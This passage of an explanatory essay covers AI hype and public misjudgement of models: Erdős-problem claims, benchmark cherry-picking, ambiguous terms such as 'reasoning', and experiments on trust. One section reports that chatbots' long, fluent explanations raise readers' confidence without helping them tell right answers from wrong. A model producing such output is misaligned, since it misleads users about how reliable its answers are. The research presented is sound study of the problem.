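- The answer to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.
- For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result and supplied a missing step. The problem asks for nearly half of any *m* points in a certain network, with no two of them linked. The old paper guaranteed (1 − *ε*)*m* points that split into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group must contain at least (1 − *ε*)*m*/2 points, which is nearly half of *m*.

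Sawhney and Sellke list published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. They also credit GPT-5 with one new idea, which helped settle problem 848 when combined with suggestions people had posted online. Sellke's job gave him a reason to present the work favourably, but anyone can look up the references, and Bloom himself called the model's literature search "already useful and impressive enough". Anyone who believed Weil would have overestimated GPT-5's ability to discover new mathematics, and Olson's account would have led people to underestimate how well it could find existing results.

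### Erdős problems in 2026

Readers who remembered only the October correction were soon out of date. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced that Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, had proved a version of problem 728. It wasn't clear that Erdős had intended this version, but two days later the system produced a proof that resolved the doubt. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), this was the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution found. A contributor who had often uncovered old solutions behind such claims searched again and this time found none. However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and solvable with known methods.

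A much more important result came in May, when an internal OpenAI model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics to disprove a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had conjectured that if we mark *n* points on a sheet of paper, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than *n*. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the disproof the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to three more Erdős problems.

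Early in 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that AI successes on math problems go viral while failures rarely get published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported his warning and cited a new database of AI attempts, in which one or two percent succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

Even a published rate can mix different achievements. When Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems marked "open", the summary figure was 13, or 1.9%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and "open" was still only the website's label for the problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four that Aletheia solved autonomously, or 0.6% of the 700. A headline saying that AI had solved 13 open problems would repeat the October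 mistake on a smaller scale.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, avoided both difficulties by fixing the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose what he considered the most interesting and difficult problems still open in August 2026, and these became 68 conjectures. A human mathematician who solved any of them should have been able to publish the result in a high-level journal. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to submit a proof that a computer could check. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none.

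Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money, which brought the total to five of the 68. One of the extra three was problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős thought that the largest number in a set of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that for large enough sets the fraction can be as small as one likes. Two of its four attempts succeeded, and these cost $405 and $1,384.

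A company could truthfully announce that its model had overturned a conjecture Erdős made as a teenager, while a sceptic could truthfully write that the best model failed on 97% of the conjectures under the standard budget. Readers need both facts, along with the total cost of the attempts, more than $220,000. Even a 3% success rate would have been remarkable a year earlier, because Bloom had removed the easy problems. Epoch AI, the research group where Adamczewski works, reports Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

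Bloom, who corrected OpenAI in 2025, changed his judgement as the evidence changed. A year later, he and Adamczewski wrote that AI solutions to three famous Erdős problems were a "watershed moment". He still held that many of the other problems AI had solved were obscure and had required small changes to known techniques.

OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems in October 2026 was unusual because outsiders could also tell roughly how many problems the company had attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company posed about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 were fully solved. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. Both numbers are impressive. The 234 is a measure of how much new mathematics now exists, but someone deciding whether to try a model on their own problem needs a figure closer to the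 6%. The release included the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't easily judge how much guidance the model had on the rest.

### Rewards for leaving out the caveats

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, puts much of the responsibility for hype on researchers and developers. She defines AI hype as any claim or description that lacks proper empirical or theoretical support. The support must come from reproducible research that holds up outside the original experiment, and the claim must be worded precisely. For example, a high score on a multiple-choice test isn't enough to show that a model understands language.

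Researchers have incentives to exaggerate. Thais describes what Steve Rayner called the "novelty trap", in which funders expect quick returns, so researchers overstate how new and how fast their work is and play down problems of safety and reliability. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics receive money from technology companies. Thais also cites the Chinese company Baidu, which went beyond exaggeration and cheated on a standard image-recognition test to improve its marketing. Journalists may lack the technical background to spot a problem, and their outlets compete for attention.

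Companies can also mislead through their choice of benchmarks, without misreporting any score. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and a company compares them on 20 benchmarks. By chance, the new model will come out ahead on about ten. If the company announces only those ten results, the new model will look better even though it isn't. Readers can't detect this from the announcement, because it omits the other ten.

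*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) follows an academic claim that spread on social media. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that language models had learned literal maps of the world. They had used simple regressions to predict the coordinates of places from a model's internal activity as it processed the places' names. The paper went viral, and most reactions on X expressed excitement and surprise, though critics objected at once. Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in a revised version, but people who had shared the first version had little reason to read the new one.

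To show that the original claim needed more evidence, Altmeyer and colleagues built a small, untrained neural network. They fed it coordinates mixed with noise, along with a large amount of random data, and applied the same kind of regression to its internal activity. The regression recovered a rough map. The network hadn't learned any geography, so recovering a map this way can't by itself show that a model understands the world.

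The experiment undermines the original finding less than it seems to, because Altmeyer and colleagues gave their network noisy coordinates, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark gave theirs only names. A model that links "Lima" to a point on the west coast of South America must have learned that information in training. Whether this counts as a map or a model of the world depends partly on how those terms are defined.

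### Words with a narrow and a broad meaning

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that the vocabulary of AI makes exaggeration easy to deny. A polysemous word has several related meanings, as "mouth" does for a person and a river. Polysemy is strategic when a speaker benefits from the audience hearing one meaning but can later claim to have meant another. They call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". For example, a company says that its model "reasons", and the public imagines something like human thought. If challenged, the company can reply that it meant only a technical procedure.

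They don't think that the speaker must intend to deceive. It is enough that experts can foresee how non-experts will hear the word, and that funders, journals and newspapers reward its use. Their main examples show how far apart the meanings can be:

| Word | What many people hear | A narrow technical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Thinking a problem through | Producing intermediate text before the final answer |
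| Introspection | Looking into one's own mind | Reporting facts about itself that a stronger model can't work out from its training data |
| Agent | Someone who forms intentions and is responsible for acts | A program that repeatedly generates text and uses software tools until a stopping condition is met |
| Hallucination | Seeing or hearing what isn't there | Producing false or invented output |

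An influential 2022 paper showed that language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. The paper described whether the network was actually reasoning as an open question, but its title left out this caveat and said that the method "elicits reasoning". A journalist who read only the title would not have known about the doubt.

The argument is persuasive about how such words can work but weaker on how often they do, because LaCroix and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the pattern and didn't count how often speakers retreat to the narrow meaning when challenged. Some of the words are also poor examples of hype. "Hallucination" may suggest a mind, but it also conveys that a chatbot makes things up, and a headline saying that hallucinations are getting worse doesn't flatter the company.

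Plain technical language can mislead as well. LaCroix and colleagues recommend neutral terms, much as McDermott did in the 1970s when he suggested that programmers call a routine G0034 until they had shown that it understood anything. But someone told that a system "generates intermediate text" might reasonably expect it to be useless at mathematics, and would then badly underrate GPT-6 Astra. Whichever term a company uses, it can help readers by also stating what the system did, on which tasks and how often.

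### Counting human-like wording

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, replaced selected examples with a count. Their program finds sentences that mention something like a model, a system or an algorithm, hides that word, and asks a language model called RoBERTa which pronoun would best fill the gap. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the sentence treats the technology as a person. The score is

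*A* = ln(*P*ₕ / *P*ₙ)

where *P*ₕ is the total probability of the human pronouns and *P*ₙ that of the non-human ones. If the human pronouns have a probability of 0.30 and the non-human ones 0.10, the score is ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means that both fit equally well. In a random sample of sentences, the average was −3.28, so "it" was typically about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

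The researchers applied this measure to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers from May 2007 to September 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts from the main archive of research on language technology. They also scored 13,719 English-language news headlines and opening lines that cited papers in the first set. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged human-like were significantly more likely to score above average.

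Wording that implies human traits became more common over time in both sets of abstracts, and was especially common in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than abstracts, even when the researchers compared them only with abstracts of papers that journalists had cited. This is consistent with journalists adding human traits when they retell research. But headlines showed no significant rise over the years, so the study doesn't support the common complaint that the press keeps getting worse. Its data end less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they show little about how coverage changed afterwards.

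Ibrahim and Cheng extended the count for research papers to December 2024, using a simpler rule that classes an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scores above zero. Among 158,847 abstracts, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% two years later. For papers about language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Because one sentence is enough, these figures don't mean that nearly half of language-model papers describe models as people throughout.

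Human-like wording is also different from exaggeration, as two examples from Cheng and colleagues show. Their program gives a high anthropomorphism score to the sceptical sentence "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes", because people are the usual subjects of verbs like "think". It gives a low score to a sentence praising DeepMind as a pioneer of models that mimic human cognition.

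To measure exaggeration, researchers would have to compare each headline with the paper it cites and record whether the journalist kept the task, the comparison group and the size of the effect. They would also need to code the company's press release, because the journalist may have copied the exaggeration from it. Bloom did this by hand for one claim and had the advantage of running the website it was about.

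Word counts can't show whether readers believed what they read. A person who reads that an algorithm "beat" doctors may assume that the newspaper report is exaggerated.

### Critics who repeat the claims

Critics can spread a company's claims too. In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts what a company says its product can do and then warns about the consequences. For example, a firm might claim that its software can change any voter's mind, with only a few satisfied customers as evidence. A campaigner who responds that the software will end democracy endorses that claim, despite having no apparent reason to flatter the firm.

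Thais cites Vinsel's point that critics as well as developers describe technology in magical or superhuman terms. LaCroix and colleagues similarly argue that ambiguous words encourage both utopian and catastrophic stories. Neither source measures how common such criticism is. The label "criti-hype" is easy to misuse, because it could be used to dismiss any alarming prediction. Even a frightening warning isn't criti-hype if it rests on a test of the system. The campaigner should have asked whether the software had changed anyone's vote in a controlled trial.

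Olson's column made the opposite error and understated what GPT-5 had done. Both errors are easier to make when the critic relies on the company's post or reactions to it rather than the original results.

### Corrections and penalties

The correction in October 2025 was quick, but it depended on luck. Weil had made a specific claim about a public list, and the one person who knew exactly what "open" meant on that list used the same social network. Few people could have corrected a vague claim about a private test so decisively.

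Mathematicians have since made such mistakes less likely. Sawhney and Sellke report that Bloom, Tao and others began to post the results when AI models searched for an existing solution and found none. A failed search doesn't prove that a problem is unsolved, but it makes that more likely. Adamczewski and Bloom went further by publishing their whole list, so that failures count as well as successes.

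Altmeyer and colleagues want other researchers to stop presenting interesting patterns inside models as evidence of general intelligence. Cheng and colleagues suggest writing that a model's performance "is poor" on a task instead of saying that it "struggles", and adding a question about human-like wording to the checklist that authors fill in before submitting a paper. These changes take little effort, but they depend on researchers, whom funders and journals reward for bold claims.

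Regulators can act when exaggeration becomes false advertising or misleads investors. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid penalties to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission cases over false statements about their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, challenged a claim of human-level performance by DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement that became final in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay money and tell past subscribers about the case, and it may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. That year the commission also ordered Workado to have reliable evidence for its accuracy claims, after alleging that its detector of AI-written text was far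 less accurate than advertised.

These cases involved small companies and statements that investigators could check against records of what the product did. A case over the claim that a model "understands" its users would be much harder to bring, because the regulator would first have to establish what the company had promised.

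## Experiments on what makes people overrate or underrate a model

A regulator can show that a company had no evidence for a claim without finding out whether any customer believed it. Since 2023, several teams have run randomised experiments on what shapes people's beliefs about AI systems, mostly with models that companies have since replaced. The use of older models matters less here than it did for test scores, because the experiments are about people. But people's habits may also change as they get used to the technology.

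### Describing a system before people use it

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues told people who were about to talk to a mental-health chatbot that it was empathetic, neutral or manipulative. According to MIT News, these introductions significantly affected how people interacted with the chatbot and how trustworthy, empathetic and effective they found it, even though they had talked to it themselves.

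The result fits Kidd and Birhane's prediction that developers' claims affect how users regard a system, but it doesn't show that anyone overrated the chatbot, because calling a chatbot very empathetic isn't a prediction that a test could contradict. The introductions also described the chatbot's motives more than its abilities.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, measured people's expectations of an AI system that didn't exist. Sixty-four people did 400 rounds of a letter task in a laboratory. In each round, a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and they had to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. The researchers told them that for half of the rounds an AI was using electrodes on their fingers to adjust the pace to their performance and stress, and that for the other half it was off. The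 pace was random throughout. Before starting, 31 participants read that the system was reliable and had improved other users' performance, while 33 read that it was unreliable and had made users perform worse.

Both groups expected the AI to help. Averaging their guesses from before and after the task, they thought they would get about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. In fact they got 90.1% right with it "on" and 89.4% with it "off", a difference of one or two letters in 200, which Kloft and colleagues attribute to a placebo effect. (They also did far better in both conditions than they had guessed.)

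Kloft and colleagues conclude that people keep high expectations of AI even after reading a negative description of it. That conclusion is a little too strong for a study of 64 people. On a seven-point scale of how much the AI would help overall, people who read the negative description answered about 0.46 points lower than the others, with a 95% interval from a full point lower to very slightly higher. The average participant was only half a point above neutral, so the negative description may have removed a good part of the optimism or none of it. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed an AI was at work.

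Many critics of hype worry particularly about human-like wording. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether such wording increases trust, using 954 people and two fictitious AI products. Each person read either a human-like or a plain description, roughly the difference between a program that "listens to your symptoms" and one that "processes the symptoms you enter", and then said how far they would trust the product. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the human-like version. Trust depended more on the combination of product type and type of human-like wording.

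This null result deserves some weight because the sample was large. If about half of the participants read each version, the 95% margin of error on the difference in average ratings would be about 0.13 standard deviations, so the study would probably have detected a substantial overall effect. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, as happened with Ana and Ben's guesses about tax questions. Human-like wording might make people trust one product more and another less.

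The content of a prediction may matter more than its stated source. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in astrology and personality questionnaires and played an investment game. Each participant then received predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology, but all made up by the researchers. Half of the participants got positive predictions and half got negative ones.

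People who got good news tended to find it valid. The statistical model's estimated rating for the AI prediction was 5.10 out of 7 in the reference group, and bad news lowered the rating by 1.19 points. The effect was about the same for all three sources, so it is evidence that people favor good news, not that they especially trust AI. People rated made-up predictions attributed to AI about as valid as those attributed to personality psychology, and 0.66 points higher than those attributed to astrology.

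The finding in the title is weaker. People who believed more strongly in the paranormal rated the AI predictions as more valid, by 0.02 points for each point on the belief scale. Participants' belief scores ranged from 15 to 95, so the difference between the two extremes is 1.6 points, which is a lot on a seven-point rating scale. Lee and colleagues write that paranormal beliefs "increased" the ratings, but they couldn't assign people's beliefs, so the result is only a correlation. Some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire, which would produce the same pattern. It's also hard to call the participants wrong, because vague statements about investing may fit nearly everyone. Psychologists have long known that people find such statements personally accurate, a tendency called the Barnum effect.

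### Judging a model as if it were a person

People also form beliefs by watching a model work. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) mentions that ChatGPT passed a business-school exam in operations management but failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry". Very few people could pass the exam but not count the letters. Someone who has seen only the exam result will therefore overestimate how well the model counts, and someone who has seen only the counting error will underestimate how well it does on the exam.

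Dreyfuss and Raux describe this habit with a simple model. An observer places everyone on one scale of ability and every task on one scale of difficulty. More able people do better on every task, and everyone does worse on harder ones. Solving a hard task is then stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. School tests rely on similar assumptions, and they work well enough for pupils. The trouble starts when the observer uses human difficulty to judge a machine. The difficulty that the observer perceives is

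*δ* = *λδ*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ₐ

where *δ*ₕ is how hard the task is for people and *δ*ₐ how hard it is for the AI. If *λ* is 0, the observer judges the machine on its own terms. If *λ* is 1, the observer assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the machine.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have *λ* = 1. They think that test-takers come in two kinds, with these chances of success:

| | Hard exam question | Easy task |
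|---|---|---|
| Able | 80% | 98% |
| Less able | 20% | 70% |

At first they think a new model is equally likely to be of either kind. Ana sees it answer a hard exam question correctly. The probability that it is able rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.8, so she expects it to succeed on an easy task with probability 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70%, or about 92%. Ben sees it fail an easy task instead. His probability that it is able drops to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 0.06, so he gives it a 24% chance of answering a hard exam question correctly.

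Now suppose the model gets 66% of both kinds right. Ana overrates it on easy tasks by 26 points, and Ben underrates it on hard questions by 42. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and their reasoning would have been sound if they were judging a person. Each saw a genuine result, so nobody exaggerated anything to them.

To test whether people think this way, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, and a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. Then 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered correctly, with small payments for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person and were not told about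 ChatGPT.

People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest. Its real success rate stayed near 80% at every difficulty level, so they overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones. Their average estimate was 80%, two points from its actual success rate. A survey that asked how good ChatGPT was at school mathematics in general could therefore have found that people's beliefs were almost exactly right.

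The researchers next showed each person a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer, either right or wrong, to an easy or hard problem. They then asked people to reconsider their estimate for a different, hard problem. Seeing ChatGPT solve a very hard problem raised confidence by about 13 points more than seeing it solve a very easy one, based on the estimated slope. A mistake on an easy problem lowered confidence by about five points more than a mistake on a hard one. Because the choice was random, these differences were caused by the answers people saw.

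The participants' guesses are defensible, because they had no record of ChatGPT's results and it is sensible to start by assuming that tasks harder for people are also harder for a program. Dreyfuss and Raux allow that this habit may come more from a lack of information than from a bias. The assumption is also less mistaken for a model whose weaknesses resemble ours, though researchers have to measure anew how well any current model fits that description. The experiment's finding about where people's guesses come from should still hold even if newer models make different errors from those of 2023.

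*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) suggests that part of the pattern has lasted. Its preregistered studies used 24 tasks, an easy and a difficult version of each of 12 types, and compared people who worked on their own with people who used AI. People overestimated the benefits of AI on the easy tasks, which included writing a short thank-you note to a birthday party guest. This was an error about how much AI helps rather than about whether its answers are right. A chatbot can write a good thank-you note and still save no time if explaining what to thank the guest for takes as long as writing the note unaided.

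### From one question to another

People may generalise differently across unrelated topics than within school mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task. In each example, a person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then revised or kept the estimate.

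With randomly chosen pairs of questions, people mostly left their estimates unchanged. They didn't think, for example, that knowing about a television sitcom had any bearing on arithmetic. So one impressive answer doesn't usually convince people that a model can do everything, which makes bewitchment somewhat less worrying. A program the researchers trained to predict the revisions estimated a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Mistakes on easy questions again had a noticeable effect. If a model answered a basic question about colour correctly, people were unlikely to revise their estimate for a complex chemistry question, but if it got the colour question wrong, they probably would.

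People sometimes generalised wrongly from a model's answers. When Llama 2, an open model from 2023, correctly worked out an economic quantity from figures on income and spending, people became more confident that it could do a sum with single-digit numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another case, it kept track of which footballer was playing where after several swaps, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle. The two puzzles were equally hard for people, so difficulty can't explain the failure. People assumed that Llama 2 would answer similar questions equally well, as most people would.

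Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can produce worse results if people trust it with questions it can't answer. For example, suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at elementary calculus. A user tries both, correctly decides to use the first only for arithmetic, and wrongly trusts the second with all three subjects. With 100 questions in each subject, the first model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the second answers 300 and gets 200 right. Whether the second is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. A student checking homework might prefer 200 right answers, whereas an engineer who can't tell which 100 are wrong might prefer the first model.

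They also report that this happens with real models when mistakes matter much more than correct answers. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. When right and wrong answers count equally, GPT-4 scores 0.569, the highest of eight models. When a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 scores lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a small early model, scores highest, at 0.392.

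That reversal is much less secure than the main data. The gap between first and last is only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The confidence figures also come from the program that predicts revisions, not directly from people. The survey never named a model, so nobody was reacting to GPT-4's reputation. At the highest stakes, the score almost entirely reflects confidence in wrong answers. The predicted confidence is nearly the same for all eight models, with a wrong answer given roughly a 60% chance of being right, so model size hardly seems to matter.

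### How silly mistakes drive people away

For evidence from outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website. Dewey sometimes misread a question and answered a different one. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, neither advice on whether to put it in the front or the back nor a comparison of baby foods would help. But a person could conceivably give the first answer, which is at least about car seats.

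The researchers found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one as more reasonable. They then took two groups of current or expecting parents, of 451 and 454 people, and showed one group the reasonable mistakes and the other the unreasonable ones. Confidence in Dewey dropped 80% more among those who saw the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, 39% of this group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable mistakes. The share who went on to use Dewey was 1.3%, compared with 3.3%, but those figures represent only about six and 15 people.

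Both groups judged the same chatbot, so at least one must have misjudged it. The parents put off by the baby food probably underrated Dewey, because parents had rated a large majority of its answers highly useful. Someone who judges a chatbot by a screenshot of its silliest error is making the same inference from less evidence.

Professionals make such errors too. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. In another, high-quality AI predictions did not make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate, because the radiologists gave the predictions the wrong weight.

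### Longer answers and more confident readers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and people can use the explanations to decide whether to believe them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works. They showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

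The researchers could compare people's estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. Chatbot users don't normally see that number. To measure calibration, they grouped the answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 36 are right (60%), and gives another 40 answers a 50% chance and 22 are right (55%). The gaps are 30 and 5 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points.

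A person can have a small calibration error and still be unable to tell good answers from bad. If a model is right half the time, someone who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated without learning anything from any explanation. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination. They paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted how often people had more confidence in the right one. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

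The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for discrimination, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. These readers were also much worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. So the models contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting errors.

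The overestimate may come partly from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. A participant who knew how often such models are right on typical questions would probably have looked overconfident on this set. This objection doesn't apply to the discrimination result, since a hard set of questions gives people plenty of wrong answers to notice.

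A further experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants saw each question in one style, and the researchers balanced the styles across questions. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, however sure the wording sounded. They did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, since discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

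Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of fluent output misleading people by itself. Nobody had praised the model, and the extra words contained nothing that readers could use to judge it, yet they trusted it more. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that chatbots explain themselves so convincingly partly because developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones. If so, developers have been selecting, perhaps unintentionally, for a quality that raises confidence without raising accuracy.

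### Warnings, plainer wording and practice

It is easy to make people trust a model less. The harder task is to get them to trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is sure of 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it is unsure of the other 50 and gets 15 right. Its overall accuracy is 60%. Users who can't tell the two sets apart might respond to different remedies as follows:

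| | Confidence in the sure answers | Confidence in the unsure answers |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 80% | 80% |
| The same warning on every answer | 60% | 60% |
| "I'm not sure" on the unsure answers only | 90% | 30% |

The blanket warning fully corrects users' average confidence but doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong. They will still accept 40 wrong answers if they accept everything, and lose 60 right ones if they reject everything. They can decide which answers to look up only if the wording differs between answers.

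Kloft and colleagues tested something close to a blanket warning in an online follow-up. All 90 participants read that an AI system was unreliable and had made people perform worse. Forty-six had to answer questions about this text correctly before continuing, while the other 44 got no feedback and could continue whatever they answered. The 44 expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. The 46 who had to understand the warning expected about three more, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. So a good part of the apparent failure of warnings to lower expectations came from people not taking them in.

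Even so, the people who had passed the check expected the AI to make them faster. They gave it 61 on a scale where 50 was neutral, compared with 70 in the other group. They knew what the text said but partly disbelieved it. The experiment used a single fictitious system, so it can't show whether such a warning would help people distinguish a bad system from a good one or just lower their expectations of both.

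In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, presenting the AI more plainly worked better in one respect. Participants delegated mathematics problems either to a person or to an AI and then saw whether their choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan", had a human-like logo and typed out its answers as ChatGPT does. For another 58, it was a nameless "black box". After 60 rounds, everyone made a final choice for ten problems of each kind.

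In the Morgan group, 34% gave all the problems to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. By the end, the black-box group's beliefs about easy and hard problems no longer rose and fell together. This suggests that people in that group learned about the two kinds of problem separately and became better at telling them apart, rather than merely trusting the AI less.

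An earlier, larger run, with 309 people, also found that fewer of the black-box group gave everything to the AI, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think that participants in that run had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so for the second run they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is plausible, but the second run's better result depends on a sample of 117 and an extra label. The black-box version also changed the name, logo, typing effect and grammar at once, so one can't credit the wording alone. That difference may explain why Inie and colleagues, who changed only a written description, found no overall effect.

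Underrating the AI could also do more harm in this experiment than overrating it. On 20 problems, the best policy yields 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average, giving every problem to the AI yields 13.2, and never using it yields 10.1. Never using the AI therefore loses 4.3 correct answers, more than three times the 1.2 lost by always using it. A remedy that scared people away from the AI altogether would have left them worse off than the overreliance it was meant to prevent.

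Practice with feedback doesn't fully correct people's misjudgments of a model. After 60 rounds with immediate results, a third of the Morgan group still relied on the AI for problems where people were 12 points better. Every participant practised, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without practice. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and never fully learned what an agent was good and bad at. They expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

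Feedback also reaches only people who keep using the model. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, for someone who fully projects human difficulty onto AI, never using it is always a stable choice. Such a person may think very poorly of AI and never see evidence against that view. Using it for only one kind of task is never stable. If the AI does better than people at that task, the person concludes that it is more able than people and uses it for the rest too. If the AI does worse, the person stops using it. Dreyfuss and Raux's theoretical model predicts that, as AI improves, such people first underrate it and adopt it too late, then overrate it and use it for too much.

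### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues provide the best evidence for a remedy that improves discrimination. People gave the least credence to answers that began "I am not sure", more to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most to those that began "I am sure". This supports Kidd and Birhane's point that hesitation is useful to a listener. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only when confidence was low, both gaps narrowed for all three models. People became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

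No participant used a chatbot that behaved this way throughout. Participants saw sure and unsure wordings at random, and the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the wording happened to fit. Real users who often read "I am not sure" might stop noticing it, or learn to rely on it more. The method also needs a model whose confidence is informative, because a model with high confidence in wrong answers would make its users confident in them too.

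Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge its answers but didn't make their own answers more accurate. With GPT-3.5, participants chose the right option 51% of the time, while the model was right 52% of the time. Across both models, they went along with the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer about colliding carts might be wrong, but they didn't know enough physics to correct it. Stated uncertainty may be more useful outside the experiment, when people can check a textbook or another source.

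### An experiment with a real headline

None of these experiments showed people a real headline about human-level performance and compared their beliefs with the model's known score. The closest ones used invented products, a system that didn't exist, or ratings such as trust and empathy that have no correct value. They show that descriptions sometimes influence people, but not how much a claim like OpenAI's about the bar exam distorted its readers' beliefs.

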